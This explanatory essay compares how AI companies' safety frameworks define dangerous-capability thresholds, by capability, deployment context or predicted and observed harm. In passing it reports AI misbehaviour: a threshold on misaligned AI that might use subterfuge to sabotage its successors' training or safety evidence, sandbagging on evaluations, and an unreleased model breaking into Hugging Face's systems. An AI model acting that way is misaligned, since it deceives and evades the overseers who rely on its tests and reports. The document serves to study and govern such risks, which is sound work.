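# Should dangerous-capability thresholds track what an AI system can do or what it causes in context?

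## What are the three ways of deciding that an AI system is dangerous?

In AI safety, a threshold is a line set in advance that triggers a response when it is crossed, such as closer scrutiny, extra safeguards, restricted release or a halt. AI companies write thresholds into their safety frameworks, which are public documents that set out how a company will handle severe risks from its most capable models. For example, a company might commit to withholding any model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon until the company has working measures to block such help. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Legislators have also begun to write thresholds into law.

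Dangerous-capability thresholds concern extreme harms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes these as severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It reports a growing consensus that frameworks should cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act against human intentions.

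There is less agreement about what the line should measure. It could measure capability, meaning what an AI can do in tests. It could measure context, meaning who uses the AI, for what purpose and with what access. Or it could measure effects, meaning the harm that the AI causes or will probably cause. These measures often give different results. A model that can write destructive software does no damage on a sealed laboratory computer, while a mediocre model can do a lot of damage if ten thousand fraudsters use it.

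### From model to harm

A model is the trained network by itself, and a system is the model together with its tools, permissions, filters and interface. The same model can be used in many systems, such as a chat window that refuses requests for malware and a coding assistant with permission to run programs on an office network.

Several steps lie between a model and any harm. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) uses the term "Misuse Chain" for the steps a misuse must go through to do damage. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Dividing the same path into model, system, actor, attempt, defences and harm helps when comparing thresholds.

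Bernardi and colleagues use the example of spear phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive messages written for particular people to get their passwords or files. A developer trains a model that writes convincing prose, builds it into a system and makes that system available. The criminal gets access and begins the attempt by generating messages and sending them to staff at an arms company, which also requires their names and contact details. The company may have trained its employees to spot such messages, installed software that flags them, or limited sensitive files to a few people who need a colleague's approval to open them. If all these defences fail, the criminal gets in, which is the initial harm. The larger impact may come later, when the criminal sells the company's documents to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to defeat it. Even then, the company can limit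 the damage if it has planted false documents among the real ones.

A threat model is a stated path, like this one, from an actor through use of the AI to a specific harm. Analysts can build one backwards from a catastrophe or forwards from something a model can do, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends combining the two. When the concern is that an AI might act on its own, the AI system is the actor.

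Some invented figures show how much the risk can change while the model stays the same. Suppose 1,000 criminals a year attempt spear phishing, 20 of them succeed with ordinary tools, and each break-in costs $100,000, for a total loss of $2 million. With a new model, 50 succeed and losses rise to $5 million. The rise from 20 successes to 50 is the model's uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the AI than with the other resources open to them. The absolute risk is the whole $5 million. The marginal risk is what the system adds to a stated baseline, which is $3 million if the baseline is ordinary tools. If a rival's model already lets 45 criminals succeed and the developer uses that as the baseline, the marginal risk is only $500,000. If companies train their staff so well that only 10 attempts succeed even with the new model, the absolute risk drops to $1 million. The model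 would get the same score on a writing test in all these cases.

A developer that compares each release only with what is already on the market can approve a series of small increases in risk that add up over time, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". A baseline fixed at a past date avoids this, but it can put a careful developer at a disadvantage to competitors with weaker safeguards.

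Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. For example, a team testing whether a model can find flaws in software might let it run code and retry many times before concluding that it cannot. Elicitation matters because a capability is always relative to conditions, and Bengio and colleagues include the phrase "in specific conditions" in their definition of capability. Safeguards are measures that reduce harm from a capable model, such as a filter that blocks phishing requests, identity checks on customers, or security that keeps thieves from copying the model.

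### Where each threshold cuts the chain

A capability threshold applies near the start of the chain. It concerns what a model or system can do when tested, without counting safeguards. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that some practitioners use "capability threshold" to mean a capability paired with the safeguards it calls for, while others mean the capability alone. The narrower meaning is the useful one here because the wider one includes safeguards, which come later in the chain.

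Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a less direct measure of danger than capability. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, so compute serves as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for harm. A compute threshold is therefore at best a first filter.

A context-based threshold cuts in the middle, at the setting: purpose, users, permissions, access to tools and surrounding defences. Effects-based thresholds cut at the far end. Applied to phishing, the various lines might look like this:

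| Threshold | What it measures | A line one could draw |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Operations used in training | Training used more than 10²⁵ operations |
| Capability threshold | Performance in tests, before safeguards | The model's messages fool trained staff as often as a professional's |
| Context-based threshold | The setting of use | The system can read a staff directory and send mail unsupervised |
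| Outcome threshold | Whether the model would enable a named harmful outcome | The model would let one person run a mass fraud from start to finish |
| Risk threshold (effects, predicted) | Estimated probability and severity of harm | Expected losses exceed $10 million a year |
| Incident trigger (effects, observed) | Harm or near misses that have happened | Investigators trace a hospital break-in to the system |

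The outcome threshold is a hybrid. It names a harm and scenarios that lead to it, but the developer then examines whether the model would enable one of those scenarios. Meta's framework took this form, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which compares company frameworks. The labels do not always match the contents, though. The paper lists Google's threshold for cyberattacks under capability, but that threshold refers to uplift sufficient for "additional expected harm at severe scale", which is a prediction about effects.

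The two effects-based forms, risk thresholds and incident triggers, work differently, though people often treat them as one. A risk threshold depends on an estimate of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and that estimate can exceed the limit before anyone is harmed. The estimate also changes whenever the estimator changes an assumption, as the invented phishing figures do. An incident trigger needs no forecast, but it cannot fire until there is a harm or near miss to observe. A lack of incidents is also hard to interpret, because the system may be harmless or nobody may have tried to misuse it yet.

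Harm from AI-assisted cybercrime is already observable. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skill who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations within a month. But waiting to observe the harm would be a poor plan for an engineered pandemic. The Frontier Model Forum lists a typical lack of adequate warning as one of the characteristics of an extreme risk.

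In practice, companies often use more than one threshold, in sequence. The Forum describes a first threshold for what it calls enabling capabilities. Crossing it signals that a model could support extreme harm if released without further protection, and leads to a second judgement about whether the developer can release the model or train it further once safeguards are in place. That judgement depends on how well the safeguards are expected to work and how resilient society is, so context and predicted effects matter once a model has crossed the capability threshold.

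### What the Seoul commitments left open

Governments did not pick one of these measures when they first asked companies for thresholds. On 21 May 2024, as an AI summit opened in Seoul, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

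*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, commits each signatory to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". In the extreme, the companies also undertake not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds. The purpose of the thresholds therefore concerns effects, because they mark where a risk becomes intolerable. But the closing definitions let a company define a threshold by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards in place, deployment contexts or other relevant factors, provided that it is possible to assess whether the model has crossed it. Whatever measure a company chooses, its risk assessments should consider capability, context and how well its safeguards work.

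This freedom made it easier for very different companies to sign the same commitments. It also meant that two signatories could both meet them while measuring different things. Jackson and colleagues reported in January 2026 that nobody had yet published a single authoritative set of thresholds marking the point the commitments describe.

### Why most companies chose capability

The Frontier Model Forum compared the options in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Compute thresholds are easy to understand and measure, but they can miss small models with harmful abilities and give evaluators too many large, harmless models to check. Risk thresholds relate most directly to outcomes in society, but the Forum considers them the hardest to apply. It calls capability thresholds an "effective compromise" because they relate more closely to harm than compute does and are easier to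 measure than risk, even while risk estimates remain uncertain. The Forum reports that they had become the most common type in company frameworks. It also considers outcome thresholds a promising compromise, since a developer can test against durable scenarios without treating every ability that has both good and bad uses as dangerous in itself.

The Forum contrasts frontier AI with aviation. US regulators limit the probability of failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account on the OECD's website of a workshop at the 2025 AI summit in Paris, cites this figure. Aviation regulators can set such a number because they have long records and know how aircraft fail. Frontier AI has little history, may fail in new ways, and has no single use over which to count failures. Some workshop participants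 were unpersuaded and pointed out that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

The case for capability thresholds is thus about what can be measured, and it does not depend on capability being what ultimately matters. The Forum acknowledges that this case would weaken if methods for estimating risk improved, and that capability thresholds used alone may miss how people use a system after release. Even so, its comparison has no separate entry for context-based thresholds, although the Seoul text had named deployment contexts as an option. The Forum's members also have an interest in the answer, because they are the companies that will have to follow whichever kind of threshold is adopted.

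Schuett and colleagues surveyed a wider group of 166 experts from government, business, academia and civil society, who favoured using several types of threshold with different roles. That statement averaged 1.13 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Support averaged 1.13 for having capability thresholds, 1.07 for risk thresholds and 0.28 for compute thresholds. In a parallel public consultation, there were 14 mentions of deployment context and a system's reach among its users. The questionnaire had no question about whether thresholds were a good tool at all, so these averages probably overstate support for them.

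The experts agreed less on how the types should connect. They gave an average score of only 0.54 to the proposal that capability thresholds should derive from risk thresholds, so that a model with the capability in question would probably pose an unacceptable risk. Private-sector respondents, about a fifth of those who stated their sector, averaged −0.08, and the rest averaged 0.70.

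## What do AI companies' safety frameworks set their thresholds on?

According to the Frontier Model Forum, the first safety frameworks appeared in late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve of these documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and puts capability thresholds first among the elements they share.

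AI companies' safety frameworks don't set thresholds only on dangerous capabilities. Some thresholds depend on how much access an AI system has, some on how fast AI is progressing, and some on expected harm. One company's document often contains several of these types.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) into effect on 8 July 2026. The policy centres on a table with four rows under the heading "Capability or usage threshold". The heading includes "usage" because only the two rows on weapons are purely about what an AI can do.

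Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons covers AI systems that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Its threshold for novel weapons concerns better-equipped groups, for example a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. A model crosses this threshold if such a team could use it to do the whole job, from designing an agent to releasing it, when a team with only the best AI models of 2023 would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon must also be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

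These are capability thresholds, but each includes part of a threat model. An evaluator needs to know who the attackers are and what they are trying to do to interpret a test result properly. The fixed 2023 baseline for novel weapons also guards against risk creep.

The row on misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, requires much less ability. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity" for acting on their own and using subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this row to apply first to AI used throughout a major AI company, where the AI could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence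 about their safety. The row might later apply to government systems.

This is mostly a context-based threshold. The same model could be below the threshold as a consumer chatbot and above it as an agent that edits a company's training code. A company could therefore cross the threshold without training a new model, by giving an existing one more permissions. It could also move back below the threshold by removing some of those permissions. The measures Anthropic recommends include restricting what AI systems can access and reviewing the code they write.

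The last row concerns AI that could automate research in fields where rapid progress might upset international security. Anthropic currently tests only for the automation of AI research, and a model can meet the threshold through either a capability or an effect. The capability is being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The effect is a doubling in the speed of AI progress, which Anthropic either observes or expects, with automated research plausibly responsible for a substantial part.

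Doubling the speed means fitting two years of progress into one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which developers use three times as much compute and their algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. At double speed, it would grow 81-fold (nine times nine) in a year. The new pace must be double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest pace the company has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.

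Anthropic wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, but it admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Version 3.0, from February 2026, referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which readers could take to mean either twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1, from April, specified progress. By July, Anthropic had also considered what would happen if AI tools sped up research dramatically but something else slowed it down, leaving overall progress level. For example, AI might double what researchers achieve while a chip shortage halves it. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the existing trend might continue.

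The drawback of this decision is that a large AI effect on research can go uncounted if something else, such as the chip shortage, cancels it out. The pace of progress could then jump as soon as the shortage ended. An equally large effect would count in the weapons rows, which compare the world with the AI to a world without it. The staff-replacement test offers some protection in the research row, because a model could meet it while overall progress looked normal.

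None of the four rows is about cyberattacks. A model that could automate hacking into banks would not meet any threshold in the table unless it also fit one of the four descriptions. Anthropic says that the policy is not meant to be comprehensive and that the company addresses some other concerns elsewhere.

### How Anthropic's thresholds changed

Anthropic has changed its thresholds when it revised its view of how an ability relates to harm. Its first policy, in 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication, roughly an AI's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. In October 2024 the company downgraded this to a checkpoint that would prompt more testing, because it had concluded that the ability, at the level it first considered, did not call for stronger safeguards. In the same revision, it dropped tests specified in advance because they could miss new risks or raise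 alarms too early.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), each capability threshold required a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level. If a model could help people with basic training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it needed level 3 protection against misuse and against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers. Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, or treat the model as having crossed it.

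As models improved, it became harder to show that they were below a capability threshold. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, it published version 3.0 of its safety framework, a complete rewrite.

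In the rewrite, Anthropic dropped fixed levels for future models because it found that a specific list of controls for each future capability was too rigid. It still uses the levels to describe the protections on its existing models. A developer whose model crosses a threshold should now make a strong argument that the danger is contained. For known weapons, for example, the argument should show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the model. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what a good argument is.

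Crossing a threshold also commits Anthropic to less than it used to. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In version 3.4, it separates what it plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following those recommendations if other companies don't. It does commit to publishing regular Risk Reports, in which it assesses the danger that remains after safeguards.

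The thresholds themselves changed less, apart from the one for novel weapons. In version 2.2, the higher weapons threshold concerned state programmes with moderate resources. A model would cross it by raising a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the standard of a world-class state programme, for instance by substantially speeding up existing processes. Version 3.3, published on 26 May 2026, revised the novel-weapons threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", and the test is now whether the AI can stand in for a scarce specialist through the whole job. A model that only made an existing programme faster might have crossed the threshold in 2025 but probably would not now.

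The new wording also depends on the empirical claim that scarce expertise is "currently the primary barrier" to such weapons. If biologists found that practical laboratory skill or access to materials was the bigger obstacle, the threshold would be in the wrong place even though no model had changed.

The effects-based part of the research threshold predates the rewrite. In version 2.2, Anthropic estimated that effective training compute, which counts both computing power and better methods, had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. It set the threshold at two years of such growth in a single year, or roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35). That number was clearer than anything in the current version, but it measured an input to AI progress, and the definition did not require automated research to have caused the increase.

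### OpenAI's two stages

OpenAI uses harm to choose which abilities to watch, then sets thresholds on the abilities. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has five criteria for a "Tracked Category". The capability must have a plausible causal path to severe harm, which for OpenAI means an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Evaluators must be able to measure abilities that closely track the potential for that harm. At least one plausible threat model must reach that severity. The harm must be new, meaning that nobody could cause it in that way, at that scale or at that cost with older tools, such as those of 2021. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.

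Three categories met all five requirements: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Because one requirement is that the danger can be measured, a serious danger can stay off the list when nobody has a good test for it. OpenAI puts some of these dangers in "Research Categories", where it works on threat models and tests. They include nuclear and radiological weapons, and sandbagging, which is when a model does worse in an evaluation than it would in real conditions. The framework does not cover persuasion, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* assigns to rules on model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

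OpenAI sets a "High" threshold for each tracked category, and a "Critical" one for unprecedented threats. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention once connected to equipment. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a High model. It must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

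OpenAI considers context after a model crosses a capability threshold, when it assesses how likely the planned deployment is to cause severe harm with safeguards in place. It also requires protection against misalignment if it uses a model rated High in cybersecurity on a large scale internally. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI, by contrast, includes how much access the AI has and how heavily it is relied on.

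OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is partly defined by an effect. A model can cross it by being a superhuman research agent, which OpenAI calls the leading indicator. It can also cross by causing a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, sustained for several months, which is the lagging indicator. Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling of the pace of progress, and a forecast of that doubling can be enough. The companies measure progress differently, so the figures are not directly comparable, but OpenAI's lagging indicator would very likely be met later than Anthropic's threshold.

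OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, defines systemic risk to include contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets its definition of severe harm much higher, at thousands of deaths. Yet the newer framework's second and third tiers for biological weapons repeat the older one's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. If OpenAI had derived its capability thresholds from an amount of harm, the lower death count would presumably have required lower thresholds. They seem to come from expert judgement about which abilities are alarming.

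The legal document also covers manipulation but sets no tiers for it. OpenAI argues that many of these risks, such as influence campaigns, are best handled through measures like monitoring after deployment. This comes close to conceding that testing the model is the wrong way to assess some harms. A message that is harmless when one person sends it can be part of a campaign when thousands of accounts send it.

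A capability finding and an actual incident both contributed to OpenAI's decision, announced on 18 August 2026, to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, a rating OpenAI confirmed in September. It also cites the fact that another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems OpenAI was building.

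Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still assessed its new models under the old structure, with the same three categories and the same High and Critical levels.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and Shanghai AI Laboratory

Google DeepMind's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark the point at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes steps to reduce that risk. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, had levels for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research.

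Several of these levels combine a capability with a prediction. The cyber threshold, for example, refers to expected harm. An evaluator who found that a model doubles the speed at which hackers work would still have to estimate how many hackers would use it and how well their targets could defend themselves before deciding whether the model had reached the threshold. One of the levels for AI research depended on an observed effect, since it applied only after people had used a model to speed up AI development and progress had risen well above its historical rate.

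Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 started with a list of catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with limited skills, and described scenarios that could lead to them. A model was at the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios and Meta could not mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. Meta would then stop development. If a model gave significant help without making a whole scenario possible, Meta would not release it before reducing the risk.

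The word "uniquely" makes the result depend on what else is available. Suppose two companies finish equally capable models a month apart, and either model would let a small group carry out an attack that was impossible before. The first model uniquely enables the attack, but one could argue that the second does not, because the group could already use the first. OpenAI based its own five criteria partly on Meta's framework, but its test for new harms gives the tools available in 2021 as an example baseline, which largely avoids this problem.

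Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It breaks each risk down into deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. In the phishing example, these would be the mail system the AI can use, the criminal, and the ability to write convincing messages. "Yellow lines" give early warning, and "red lines" mark intolerable risk, at which point the developer should suspend development or deployment. This framework treats context more formally than any of the others. It is also the most demanding for evaluators, who have to know where a system will run and who might use it in an attack. Developers often cannot know either before release, and they have almost no control over them after publishing a model for anyone to download.

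The table sorts the main thresholds by what an evaluator would have to establish.

| Framework and threshold | What must be true | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | AI significantly helps people with basic training | Capability |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | AI replaces a scarce specialist for a well-funded team | Capability |
| Anthropic, misaligned AI | Heavy reliance, wide access and a moderate capacity for subterfuge | Mostly context |
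| Anthropic, automated research | AI could replace all research staff, or AI progress doubles | Capability or effect |
| OpenAI, biology, High | AI gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021 | Capability |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time | Capability or observed effect |
| Google DeepMind, cyberattacks | Uplift large enough for additional expected harm at severe scale | Capability and predicted effect |
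| Google DeepMind, faster AI research | Use of AI has pushed progress well above its historical rate | Observed effect |
| Meta, critical level | The model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Outcome and context |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Environment, threat source and capability combine into an intolerable risk | Context and capability |

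Thresholds for AI research refer to effects more often than other thresholds do. One likely reason is that an AI company can observe its own research speeding up, whereas observing the effects of a biological weapon would mean waiting until it had caused harm. The speedup is also gradual, so a company might notice it while there is still time to respond.

### What comparisons across companies find

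METR says the frameworks share thresholds at which specific capabilities would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. This description fits most of the weapons thresholds well. It fits Anthropic's row on misaligned AI poorly, but METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which did not yet have that row.

SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, was more critical. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would have scored only 52%, so the low scores partly reflect shortcomings that all twelve share. SaferAI's standard is demanding for such a young field, and the scores are based on companies' written frameworks, which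 may differ from their practice.

SaferAI found that nearly all the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on how much risk the company would accept. Without such a number, outsiders can check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold but not whether the threshold is set at the right level. SaferAI also found that companies generally did not specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, although the Seoul commitments call for stopping in extreme cases.

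## Why measure capability if harm is what matters?

In their 2024 paper *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI call a model's capabilities an imperfect proxy for risk, because many other factors affect whether the model causes harm. They consider a limit on risk more principled than a limit on capability, but recommend that companies base their decisions mainly on capability for now.

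### What capability tests offer

One reason to measure capability is that a developer can test a model before anyone outside the company uses it, when there is no harm to count. The developer could forecast the harm instead, but Koessler and colleagues consider the results of capability tests much less uncertain than risk estimates. Risk is hard to estimate partly because the record of incidents is short and partly because no single organisation has all the relevant facts. AI companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence on attackers and society's weak points.

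Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A capability threshold lets a company act as soon as a model can do something dangerous, before anyone is harmed. The drawback is that a company may restrict a model that nobody would have misused.

Capability thresholds also suit products with no fixed use. People use the same language model to write poems, fix software and plan experiments, and a model that helps chemists find new medicines might help terrorists find new poisons. A developer couldn't list every setting in advance and set a threshold for each, but it can test for a dangerous skill that would matter in many of them.

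Finally, a capability threshold still applies after the developer loses control of the model. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers. If someone steals the weights, or the developer publishes them, the developer's filters and rules about users no longer protect anyone. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall published weights and that users can remove the safeguards more easily. Copies keep the model's abilities, so a test done without safeguards still shows what they can do, whereas a context-based threshold covers only the setting the developer controlled.

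### The inability argument

These advantages depend on the inability argument, which comes from work on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers already write safety cases for nuclear plants and railways.

A model that cannot do a task, and cannot help anyone else do it, adds nothing to the danger from that task in any setting. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) explain the argument by listing reasons a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber might be in jail (control) or too honest to steal (trustworthiness), or the head of a security company might vouch that the diamond is secure (deference). The robber might also be an infant who cannot walk (inability), in which case nobody needs to know anything about the locks, the guards or the robber's character.

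Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Anyone who wants to cause a certain harm must complete certain tasks.
- The model cannot do those tasks or help with them, even with its safeguards removed.
- The list of routes to the harm is complete.
- Therefore, the model will not contribute to the harm.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could make this argument about cyberattacks. One route it considers involves someone with technical skills but no security expertise who wants to attack critical national infrastructure. The model gives this person dangerous uplift if it makes them as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice. Testers can't try this on real infrastructure, so they use proxy tasks, safe exercises that should predict performance on the dangerous task. Here, the model has to find and exploit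 flaws in a practice system to retrieve hidden text. The developer sets the pass mark by measuring how well non-experts and apprentices do without the model. If non-experts with the model's help still fall below the apprentices' standard, the developer concludes that the model doesn't give dangerous uplift by this route.

The template starts with the easiest routes to serious harm, on the assumption that a model that can't manage those can't manage harder ones either. This saves a lot of testing, but it works only if the things that are easy for people are also easy for AI. Bengio and colleagues describe AI capabilities as "jagged", because leading systems do well on some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. A model could therefore fail at the easy route and succeed at a harder one that nobody tested.

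Testers also cannot try kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. For these, Goemans and colleagues rely on the developer to watch for them after release and take the model offline if necessary. That is no longer an inability argument, and it gives little protection once the weights are public.

A model that lacks an ability cannot contribute to harms that require that ability, but a model that has it may never harm anyone. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats dangerous capability as a potential, separate from actual harm. When a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer can no longer make the simplest argument for its safety, that it lacks the ability, and needs another one.

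As AI improves, developers can rule out dangerous capabilities in fewer models. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) expected early safety cases to argue that a system lacks dangerous capabilities, and later ones to argue that nobody will use those capabilities to cause unacceptable harm. Clymer and colleagues rated capability tests as practical and potentially strong evidence, but doubted that they would work for much more useful systems. An AI able to automate half of a large economy's cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities too. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making weapons. More recently, OpenAI gave Astra a Critical rating in cybersecurity. For models like these, a capability threshold can show that safeguards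 are necessary, but not that they are good enough.

### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold

Even a weak model might help an attacker slightly, so a developer has to decide how much help is too much. Companies have mostly relied on judgement for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI only partial credit for its definition of severe harm, because the company does not explicitly link its capability thresholds to that definition. Koessler and colleagues propose a three-step method for making that link.

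1. **Set the risk threshold.** The company or regulator states which harm counts, where, over what period and against what baseline. A period of one year fits the business cycle, but a biological weapon may take several years to build, so a one-year limit could miss it. If the limit is on added risk, it should be in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.
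2. **Build a risk model.** This maps the routes from the AI to the harm. A complete map is extremely difficult to make for a general-purpose technology, so the first versions may cover only a few important scenarios.
3. **Find the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit.** The evidence can include near misses, small-scale harms and trends. Analysts can also change the assumptions to see how much the answer moves. The resulting level of capability becomes the threshold, and crossing it triggers safeguards that should bring the risk back under the limit.

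As an invented example, suppose 20 groups attempt a biological attack each year, each with a 0.1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.999²⁰, or about 98.0%, so the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is about 2.0%.

Suppose the risk threshold allows AI to add one percentage point, for a total of about 3.0%. If *p* is each group's chance of success with AI, the risk reaches this limit when 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰ ≈ 0.030, which gives *p* ≈ 0.0015. Each group's chance of success can therefore rise only from 0.1% to about 0.15%.

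Nobody can run thousands of attempted attacks to measure how often they succeed, so the developer needs something testable. Suppose only 10% of groups get through one laboratory step, and 1% of those complete the rest of the attack, for an overall success rate of 0.1%. If AI helps only with the laboratory step, a limit of 0.15% on overall success corresponds to a 15% pass rate on that step. Evaluators could have novices attempt a harmless version of the step with and without the model. The capability threshold would be an increase in the pass rate from 10% to 15%. Detecting such a small difference reliably would take roughly 700 people in each half of the trial, by the usual statistical standards.

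This method helps companies treat different risks consistently. If a company derives its cyber and biological thresholds from the same limit on deaths or damage, it does not accidentally tolerate much more risk in one area than in the other. The method also makes companies consider likelihood. Koessler and colleagues found that companies seemed to focus mostly on whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and less on how likely that was. Neglecting likelihood can make thresholds too strict, since attackers may have no access to the model or society may have strengthened its defences. But a threshold that accounts for likelihood depends on facts about the world that can change.

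### What happens when the assumptions change

The table shows how the invented risk changes when one assumption is wrong.

| Situation | Groups | Success per group without AI | Success per group with AI | Yearly chance of an attack with AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI exactly at the derived threshold | 20 | 0.10% | 0.15% | 3.0% | 1.0 point |
| AI at the threshold also doubles the number of groups | 40 | 0.10% | 0.15% | 5.9% | 3.9 points |
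| AI doubles the number of groups but gives no extra skill | 40 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 3.9% | 1.9 points |
| Defences weaken, and AI still raises success by half | 20 | 0.20% | 0.30% | 5.9% | 2.0 points |
| Attackers get twice the success rate that testers predicted | 20 | 0.10% | 0.30% | 5.9% | 3.9 points |

AI might double the number of groups attempting an attack by making it look achievable to people who would otherwise never have tried. The same capability would then add about 3.9 points, nearly four times the limit. Doubling the number of attempts would add 1.9 points even if the model gave no extra skill, so no threshold on skill could keep the risk within the limit. The derived threshold is therefore valid only while its assumptions about the attackers are true. Goemans and colleagues recognise this gap in their template and call for a fuller account of uplift that includes larger and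 more frequent attacks.

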